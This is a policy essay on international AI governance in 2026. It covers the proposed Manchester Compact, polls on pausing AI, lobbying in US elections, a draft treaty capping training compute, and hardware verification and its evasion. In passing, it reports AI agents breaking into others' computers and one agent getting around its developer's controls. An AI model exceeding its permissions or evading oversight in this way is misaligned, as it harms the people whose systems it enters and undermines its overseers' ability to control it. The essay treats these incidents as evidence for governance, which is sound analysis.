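Britain wants to bring the discussion back to a larger group. In 2027 it will chair the G20, a club of large economies that includes both the United States and China. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the chairmanship to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four parts the compact would have. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice and step in when it doesn't. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good ends and is kept from bad actors. The independent checks are the most demanding part because they would let outsiders into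 companies, but the outline doesn't say who the experts would be or what would happen to a company that refused.

Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government. The institute believes AI could become more capable faster than people learn to control it, though it stresses that it is very uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham admitted the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. The institute was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026.

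As of early December, the Miami summit had not yet taken place. The United States, which is hosting it, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports. G20 leaders issue political statements by consensus, so one determined member can weaken or block a text. Political opposition to global rules within the United States makes a strong compact even less likely.

Britain's offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries has a better chance of succeeding. Testing methods resemble goods whose supply depends on the single best effort, and countries can use them without ratifying an agreement.

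### Do shared principles count as cooperation?

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Does it bind? | Can others check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–26 | From 28 countries and the EU to nearly 90 countries and organisations | No | Mostly too vague to check |
| Seoul company promises, 2024 | 16 companies at first | No | Partly, from what companies publish |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Mostly Western countries | Yes, once ratified | Through countries' own reports |
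| Nuclear statement, 2024 | United States and China | No | No |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members | No | They contain no limits to check |
| Incident channel, 2026 | United States and China | No published duty to report | Only if the victim finds the incident itself |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | United States and China, by Bessent's account | No | No |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | G20 members | Probably not | Experts would check developers |

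A Cambridge study of 1,041 policy documents found more common ground on AI than expected. China and the United States also showed common ground in 2024, when China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in the UN General Assembly and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI. The Assembly adopted both without a vote.

Policy documents show what governments are willing to say, and governments give up little by saying that AI should be safe and under human control. The United States and China backed each other's resolutions while Washington was restricting China's access to chips and Beijing was trying to develop replacements. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes what governments would otherwise have done. By that measure, most of these principles don't count as cooperation, and they wouldn't help at all in a prisoner's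 dilemma.

They could help more in a stag hunt, where a government that finds its own fears in a rival's documents has some reason to expect the rival to hold back too. This evidence is weak, because a government that planned to race would publish much the same documents.

Principles can also become obligations, as the voluntary guidelines on nuclear accidents did after Chernobyl. After an AI accident, governments could make incident reporting compulsory much faster if the United States and China had already agreed on what an incident is.

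## The domestic politics of AI: public opinion, industry and government

Each G20 government that joined Britain's proposed compact would have to get it accepted at home. In nearly every country where pollsters have asked, most people want stricter rules for AI. Fewer surveys cover agreements between countries, and the answers depend heavily on the alternatives the pollster offers.

### What voters say they want

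*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which the AI Policy Institute, an American research group, asked 1,007 likely voters about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

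Putnam pointed out that people judge a deal by comparing it with having no deal. An American president who wanted to join a halt to AI training might therefore persuade voters if they thought the alternative was no rules at all, but fail if opponents promised domestic safety standards instead.

Polls about a pause vary for a similar reason. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% of 1,509 American adults favoured pausing work on systems that outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, and 16% opposed it. Respondents were told that some experts had proposed the idea but were given no reason to reject it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt, found about the same level of support.

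In a September 2026 poll for the news outlet Politico, more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States) had to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it for the sake of its benefits. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, 45–51% chose a pause and 31–40% chose to continue. In a separate British poll that month, reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, 37% supported pausing the most powerful systems until safeguards are stronger, and another 18% supported stopping them altogether. Public support for a pause is therefore probably closer to half than to two-thirds.

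The best evidence on public support for international AI rules comes from an experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Their preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as strong.

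Respondents in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international rules to national ones. That preference matters most in China and the United States, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans showed no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less than others about putting safety before innovation, although their views on international rules did not clearly differ. If officials and legislators resemble this group, polls of the general public overstate how strongly the people who would negotiate an agreement want to put safety first.

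Other American surveys have found similar results. In May 2026, a Fox News poll asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Of these, 51% chose coordination and 49% chose independence (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The AI Policy Institute found more support, with 55% for coordinating standards and 26% against, but its question was about coordinating with allies, which excludes China.

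A specific treaty can poll much better. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gave people arguments for and against a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Afterwards, 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. Republicans and Democrats supported it almost equally. But a weapons ban would not affect ordinary AI products, whereas a cap on training would delay better versions of them.

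### If the rival doesn't slow down

Most surveys suggest that voters would accept falling behind China, contrary to what opponents of strict AI rules often say. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters chose careful development, while two in ten chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The second survey's question is a weaker test than it looks, because a voter may assume that the United States can be careful and still win.

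CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults surveyed in September, found that Americans want to slow AI down but that most also think the country must develop it faster than China. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 79% of Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Slowing down and staying ahead are easiest to reconcile if China slows down too, so a joint limit might be more popular than a limit on American companies alone.

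Researchers don't seem to have tested whether public support for staying in an AI agreement depends on China's compliance. The most useful experiment would tell some respondents that China was keeping the agreement and others that it was cheating, then compare their support for staying in. The nearest equivalent is a survey experiment in GovAI's 2019 report *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Americans who read about the risks of an arms race became more favourable to cooperating with China, relative to investing in military AI. However, that experiment varied the argument people read, not China's behaviour. In climate experiments by Aklin and colleagues, promises to act if others did failed to raise support, which is a reason not to assume that a joint AI limit would be popular.

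Voters may also misjudge who is ahead. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults in which 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was. A freeze at current levels would preserve American companies' lead. But voters who believe China is ahead would think a freeze made China's lead permanent, and opponents of a treaty could easily exploit this.

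### Has AI become a partisan issue?

Americans of both parties want rules for AI companies, but they disagree much more about speed and rivalry:

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards are better than no regulation | 82% | 77% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | 83% | 77% | Balara, May 2026 |
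| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | AP-NORC, autumn 2026 |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | 34% | 54% | Pew Research Center, June 2026 |
| The US should coordinate with other countries, not act alone | About 60% | About 40% | Balara, May 2026 |

The partisan gaps are about five percentage points on domestic rules and 20 or more on questions relevant to an international limit. Republicans are also divided. In the Politico poll, 44% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 favoured a pause and 40% opposed one. But nearly half of them said the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

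Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. About four in ten Americans trust neither party on the issue, according to the AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). It is also hard to tell whether the parties are moving apart. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation in April 2025. That gap is wider than the gaps on domestic rules a year later, but the questions were different.

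On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their test results with the government. This fits the prediction that reversals follow changes of party. A treaty would last longer than an order, but it would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, including many Republicans whose voters mostly want the country to act alone.

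### Washington against the states

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so the states have written their own. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the moratorium, according to Eichen and colleagues.

Trump then tried to restrain the states with an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. He argued that American companies can't win a race against China if they have to satisfy fifty different sets of rules. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and later that month New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which from January 2027 will require large developers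 to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. California already had a similar law.

These state laws have some bearing on diplomacy, because the incident channel with Beijing depends on companies reporting accidents at home. The reports go to state officials, so the federal government would still need an arrangement to receive them. If the courts struck down the state laws before Congress passed a replacement, there might be no reports to receive.

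Trump's objections to global rules resemble his objections to state ones. He has made beating China in AI a top priority for the economy and national security, and fears that slowing down would give China the advantage. In September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, 2026). Other opponents of regulation stress the benefits that early rules might hold back. AI is speeding up the search for new drugs, giving more people access to legal and medical expertise, and letting small businesses do work that once required large ones.

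Some also doubt that the polls reflect settled opinion. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American group that favours new technology, says in Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper report, that fear of AI is outpacing experience with it. A third of respondents to the survey it discusses had never or hardly ever used AI. If Chilson is right, support for strict limits could fall as more people find AI useful. But it could also rise, since some of the people who know AI best are calling for caution.

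The administration prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord under which companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Companies that publicly disagree about whether to slow down all signed it, which suggests the accord is shallow in the sense that Downs and colleagues apply to treaties.

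### Money and votes in November 2026

People can support a policy in a poll without giving up anything else they want, so elections are a better test of how much they care about it. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) cites a poll in which 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". The wording of the question gave respondents a reason to favour regulation, and in a real election they would also have to weigh prices, immigration and other issues.

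Two funding networks tried to influence the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules. Public First Action, part of the same effort, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* explains that the networks disagree mainly about whether a national law should override state laws.

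NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These success rates are weak evidence of what voters wanted, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

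A Democratic primary in Manhattan in June attracted the most attention. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so the result was not a clear victory for industry money. In South Carolina, pro-industry committees spent more than $4 million on a Republican senator, Darline Graham, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

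Democrats did well across the country, so AI alone can't explain results like that. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe how Democrats in several states campaigned against the AI industry and its data centres. They quote a Republican lobbyist who said the "beat China" message "did not resonate at all" in places where it needed to. That is one person's opinion, though it fits the surveys in which most Americans preferred safety to staying ahead.

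Accounts differ on how much AI mattered to voters. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or a major factor in their decision. Days before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. These findings can both be true, since the exit poll combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills, and a voter can call several issues major. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, but people who vote against a local data centre may have no view on an AI treaty with China.

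Olson's theory predicts that a few companies with a lot at stake will organise better than a public whose members each have a small stake. As predicted, the opposition to regulation came from a small number of companies and investors, but so did much of the money supporting regulation. The public had well-funded advocates partly because one AI company chose to fund them.

The system also favours whoever wants to stop a law. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress and normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can then veto it. A spokesman for Leading the Future made this point after the election. His network can lose many races and still have enough allies in the Senate to block a bill, and a treaty needs even more Senate votes than a bill.

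### A divided industry

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic promised to do the first on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match it. Neither company promised to slow down if others did not, as one would expect of companies that want restraint but fear losing ground. A second essay in November set out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Industry employees also called for restraint in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

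Some companies did pause work. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models after another agent got around its controls. These pauses delayed the companies' work, so they are better evidence of concern than an essay is. But a company whose systems have just broken into someone else's computers also has legal, commercial and regulatory reasons to pause, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

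Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns without one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned in December 2025 that regulation by individual US states would bring the industry to a halt. Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers, so a cap on training would threaten its sales no matter which developer was in the lead.

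Colgan and colleagues argue that owners fight policies that reduce the value of what they own. This theory fits Nvidia well, but it fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic depends almost entirely on selling advanced AI and yet asks for limits on it. One explanation is that Anthropic hopes to gain from rules. A company that already pays for safety tests and audits loses little when the law requires them, while competitors that skip them have to start paying for them. Large developers can also afford compliance more easily than new ones.

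Anthropic's leaders may equally believe what they say about the danger. Sincere concern and commercial interest are hard to tell apart, because both would lead a company to support rules that everyone must follow. Anthropic would give stronger evidence of sincerity if it supported a rule that cost it more than it cost its rivals, or opposed a rule that protected it from new competitors.

A treaty could succeed even if AI companies support it for commercial advantage. DuPont's support helped the ozone agreement, although the company expected to profit from substitutes. But the motive would affect the treaty's details, because a company seeking an advantage will favour audits it can pass and resist a cap that would stop its next model.

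Employees also have some power. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many OpenAI staff objected to its campaign against Bores. Skilled researchers are scarce and can move to a competitor, so their employers have reason to listen to them. A government negotiating limits on AI might find allies inside the companies it wants to restrain, whereas climate negotiators rarely found allies in oil-producing countries.

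### What China and the European Union could accept

China's leaders face no competitive elections, but they have promised growth. In surveys, the Chinese public is among the most supportive of regulating AI and also unusually optimistic about the technology. South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026) describes attitudes as "strikingly positive". Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese respondents did not clearly prefer safety to innovation. People in China may be careful about what they tell pollsters, so these results are less reliable than American ones. In a 2024 survey cited by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, about 61% of students at elite Chinese universities thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

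Kyle Chan of Brookings told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2026 that China has less money for AI than the United States and that American export controls restrict its supply of advanced chips. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, more than Alibaba said it would invest over three years. China's "AI Plus" policy aims to spread AI throughout the economy, and existing models can largely do this. A cap on training the very largest models might therefore disrupt China's growth plans less than American companies' plans. But a cap at today's levels would also preserve the American lead, so Beijing would probably ask for something in return, most obviously access to chips. Congress would find that very hard to accept. Even among Democrats, 61% told the AI Policy Institute that they support controls on AI exports to adversaries.

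Chinese experts take the danger of AI seriously. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of their warnings, including one that AI could eventually cause human extinction. MIRI is an American research institute that wants an international halt to advanced AI development, and its report leaves out discouraging signals because it was meant to collect promising ones.

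The European Union has less to lose from limits on frontier AI because it has hardly any companies that build it. Magyar Nemzet names Mistral, in France, as the one significant exception. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, has welcomed calls for more caution with the most powerful models, invited the leading laboratories to talks, and proposed working with other countries on testing and early warning. The EU has also been spending billions on supercomputers to catch up with the United States and China. A permanent cap would leave Europe dependent on American models, so European governments would have good reason to support shared tests while asking for room for Mistral to grow. In negotiations, the EU can't offer to stop building systems it doesn't have, but it can offer access to its large market, which American AI companies would be reluctant to lose.

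## Proposed AI agreements and whether they could be verified

Governments can't bargain over who gives up what until someone writes down what an agreement would require. For a ban on superintelligence, the most complete attempt is a fifteen-article draft treaty that four MIRI researchers published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They admit that governments don't yet want such a treaty.

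### What the draft treaty would require

A council of the United States and China would run the agreement, and a technical body would do the daily work. Other countries could join, but at first only those two would have a veto. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the rules would eventually have to cover everyone.

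The draft would ban anyone from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many, so companies would have to train with less computation than they had already used. For training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to show its code and data and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller projects would need no permission, and people could keep using existing models.

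Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. It does not restrict research on particular applications, such as drug discovery.

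Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a registered site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect hobbyists. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Companies could keep their large data centres, but owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into bigger sites and use them remotely.

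National intelligence agencies would do much of the checking. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, and each would judge for itself whether the other was complying. This suits two governments that trust neither each other nor an international agency. Inspectors could also visit suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the council would have to approve each visit by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar weakness. A veto would arouse suspicion, but such suspicion can be wrong, as it was when Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors.

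Members wouldn't sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stayed out. This form of issue linkage should deter free riding better than most climate proposals, because a country without chips can't easily build what the others have given up. If a country worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. That promise might hold when the target is a small country, but a nuclear power seems very unlikely to accept an air strike because it had signed a treaty.

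A member could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. This would stop a country from using the treaty as cover while it prepared to race. The rule would solve the commitment problem if it could be enforced, but nobody could force the United States or China to hand over its chips, so between those two the agreement would still have to be self-enforcing.

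The draft addresses domestic politics least. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take control of chips by using its constitutional power to seize private property, provided it compensates the owners. The Senate would still have to approve a treaty.

### When would the limits end?

The draft agreement has no end date and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues offer only examples of what might justify lifting the limits, such as a years-long record of solving the problem of controlling AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that the question of how an agreement would end has been neglected, though it would matter a great deal to governments deciding whether to sign. A government's view of AI may change within a few years, and the benefits it gives up could be large. If it saw no way out, it might refuse to join, or join and later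 cheat. Fearon's argument about bargaining also suggests that an open-ended agreement would be harder to reach, because governments haggle harder over terms that will bind them for longer.

A condition for ending the limits should track the real danger and be easy to check, but Finke finds that these aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to check but unrelated to how dangerous AI is, and companies would spend the last months preparing to restart. A long period without AI accidents is also fairly easy to recognise. It would prove little about more powerful models, though, and anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause accidents on purpose.

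Technical tests might track the danger better, but they can mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke recommends limits lasting five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. If governments couldn't agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. A government that wanted the limits to end could therefore reject every proposal and wait.

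In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest frontier data centre built so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to build one. The short notice period would make the treaty easier to sign than MIRI's draft, but also easier to abandon. A government that mainly fears a sudden race with its partner would get very little warning.

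### How checking could work

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware-based methods and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed.

Counting chips is the easiest part of verification. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines essential for producing them. Inspectors could use serial numbers to track new chips from the factory. Finding chips already sold is harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000.

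That uncertainty leaves room for serious cheating. Since 16 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in two years, 3,200 of them could perform 10²⁶ in one year, a hundred times the draft's limit. They would cost about $100 million at 2025 prices, which many governments could afford.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing the electricity a data centre uses with what its declared chips should need, since a large excess could mean hidden chips. Working out what the chips are doing is much harder. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that forbidden computing leaves no physical trace for an inspector to find. Software can recognise AI training from electricity use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but only when the operator cooperates.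 Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work.

Inspectors could learn more by rerunning part of a declared computation and checking that the result matches, although they might need to see the developer's code and data. They could also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model needed much faster connections than using a finished one, so slow cables would prevent most training while leaving existing services running.

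AI chips could eventually provide evidence of how they were used. The H100 already counts its operations, but its makers designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose sealing a second processor in with the AI chip to prove what the chip had done or block forbidden work. If the United States and China didn't trust each other's designs, each could supply its own guard processor, and the chip would run only when the two processors agreed. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

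Inspectors would also have to test these chips for tampering. If they took apart one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips. They would almost certainly miss a single altered chip, and Aarne and Petrie think one might be enough to steal a powerful model.

Whistleblowers can reveal secret sites or forbidden research that no sensor detects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, so a large secret project would have to recruit from a small group that foreign governments could watch. The draft offers informants and their families protection and asylum. But the Soviet germ weapons programme employed far more people than that, and the ban on such weapons had been in force for 14 years before Pasechnik exposed the programme.

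| Method | What it shows | What it misses | How ready it is | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | How much computing power a country has | What the chips are doing, and small hidden sites | Feasible for new chips, harder for old ones | Where the data centres are, including military ones |
| Inspecting data centres | Number of chips and, with enough access, their use | Undeclared sites | Simple checks now, reliable checks of use later | Possibly code, data and models |
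| Hardware that reports or limits use | Operations performed | Older chips and skilled tampering | Years away | Little, unless it has a hidden flaw |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites, research and intentions | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Needs laws and safe channels, not new technology | Anything the informant knows |

A register of data centres would also show an attacker where to strike. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips in known places, because governments could disable them more easily. But a government that fears an attack may conclude that its chips are safer hidden. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in arms control.

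### When such an agreement would be stable

Even if checking works, each side might still gain by cheating. Aarne and Petrie study this with a simple model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two countries. Winning the AI race is worth *W*, and losing it is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. If the agreement breaks down, a catastrophe follows with probability *d*. Otherwise, the country that cheated first wins with probability *p*. The agreement is stable as long as cheating is worth less than keeping it:

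*W*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, neither side gains by cheating while the cheat's chance of winning is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, that limit falls to 56%. A large enough risk makes cheating pointless even for a certain winner. This happens once *d* is above 1 − 1/*W*, or a third in the first example. (Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/*W*, which doesn't follow from their own formula.)

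The country in the lead is harder to satisfy. Suppose it has an 80% chance of winning the race without an agreement. With *W* at 1.5 and a 10% risk, racing is worth 1.08 to it, so it won't sign. It would sign only if it put the risk above 17% or got concessions from the country behind.

All these numbers are guesses, and the model probably overstates how stable agreements would be. Aarne and Petrie concede that most governments would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the first example falls from 74% to 68%.

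Fear that the other side will cheat can also destroy an agreement that neither side wants to break. In the first example, with *p* at 70%, honesty towards an honest partner is worth 1 and cheating about 0.95. But if the partner cheats first, an honest country gets only 0.41, compared with 0.68 if both had raced from the start. It should therefore stay honest only if it is at least 83% sure that its partner will too. Faster detection reassures honest governments as well as deterring dishonest ones. If it cuts *p* to 55%, a country needs to be only 21% sure of its partner to stay honest.

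How an agreement would collapse depends on what the hardware does. If chips only report their use, both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so each can respond to cheating at once, which keeps *p* close to a half. But both could then switch all those chips to forbidden training within days, and the race that followed might be faster and more dangerous than the one they had stopped.

Chips that block forbidden work would make a sudden race less likely. But a country that secretly found a way around the restrictions could use its own chips freely while its rival's stayed restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think chips that only report would usually make an agreement more stable. They make an exception for a world in which a few hours of cheating could bring victory, which they consider unlikely at present.

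### Less ambitious agreements

Incident reporting needs hardly any verification. Shared tests require slightly more trust. If two governments each tested their own companies' models and exchanged the results, they might come closer to agreeing on when a model becomes dangerous, but neither could tell whether the other had left out its worst findings. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China start with standards for models that anyone can download, which would cover dangers such as biological weapons. Each side could then test the other's models itself.

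Joint safety research doesn't depend on both sides contributing, but a method for making AI obey its owner would also make a rival's military AI more reliable. Research into verification carries less of this risk. American and Chinese engineers may have to do some of it together anyway, because each side would want to check the design of a guard processor for hidden flaws.

None of these measures would slow the race, but starting the verification research early would be useful. The engineering takes years, and a government that suddenly wanted a limit after a disaster couldn't finish it in a few weeks. Ansari also warns that chip production may spread to more companies, which would make chips harder to track.

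### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. If a country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by hacking if possible and by attacking data centres if necessary. Each country would expect this and so would not try. They called the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Against racing to AGI* also considers carefully designed deterrence a possible alternative to racing.

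The attraction is that a government doesn't have to believe its rival's promises or persuade a parliament to ratify anything, but it does have to know when to attack. If 5% of large AI projects were bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies flagged 90% of those and 10% of harmless projects, about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly be attacking civilian businesses, and the victims might strike back.

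Past sabotage offers little reassurance about a contest between countries of similar strength. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer program called Stuxnet to wreck Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran was much weaker than its attackers, whereas China could respond to the United States in kind.

The threat of sabotage would also give governments a reason to bury their data centres and keep copies of their models elsewhere, which would make a later agreement harder to verify. MIRI's draft relies on sabotage too, but only as a last resort, and it specifies in advance which activities would justify an attack. Agreed limits would give a wrongly suspected government a way to prove its innocence, though they would not prevent false alarms.

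### Objections and replies

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that China could accept outsiders inspecting its models, and MIRI's draft gives it reason to worry. Developers would have to give the technical body copies of larger new models on request. Under one article, no country would get access to models it didn't train unless the owner agreed, but another article requires the technical body to share all the information it receives with Washington and Beijing. A narrower agreement, under which inspectors only counted chips and measured electricity, could avoid most of these problems. American companies might resist inspection as strongly as China would, since they are ahead and have more to hide.

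Improvements in training efficiency are a more serious problem. If the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year, negotiators who relied on chip limits alone would have to lower the threshold from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Restricting research would slow this down, but research limits are the hardest part of the draft to check, because a few people with ordinary computers can invent a better method.

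Existing models may also help find such methods. Scher and colleagues assumed in 2025 that AI couldn't yet speed up AI research much, and warned that if it could, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. By late 2026, American company leaders and at least one senior Chinese expert agreed that AI had begun to help improve itself. The objection has therefore become stronger since MIRI published the draft.

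Another worry is that restraint would reward the least scrupulous governments. Keeping chips under inspection, rather than destroying them, would reduce the danger to an honest government because it could restart AI development quickly after discovering a cheat. But a cheat could also start quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country without any chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other countries much longer to stop it. The choice depends on whether governments trust inspectors to notice cheating within weeks.

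Finally, the people who enforce an agreement might abuse their power. Scher and colleagues reply that a successful race could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people, which would be worse. Aarne and Petrie suggest restricting only specialised AI chips, requiring several governments to approve any rule change, and always allowing small computations. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China each a veto, which protects them from each other, but together they could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. Countries that already resent the privileges of the nuclear powers could reasonably ask for a vote before they register their chips.
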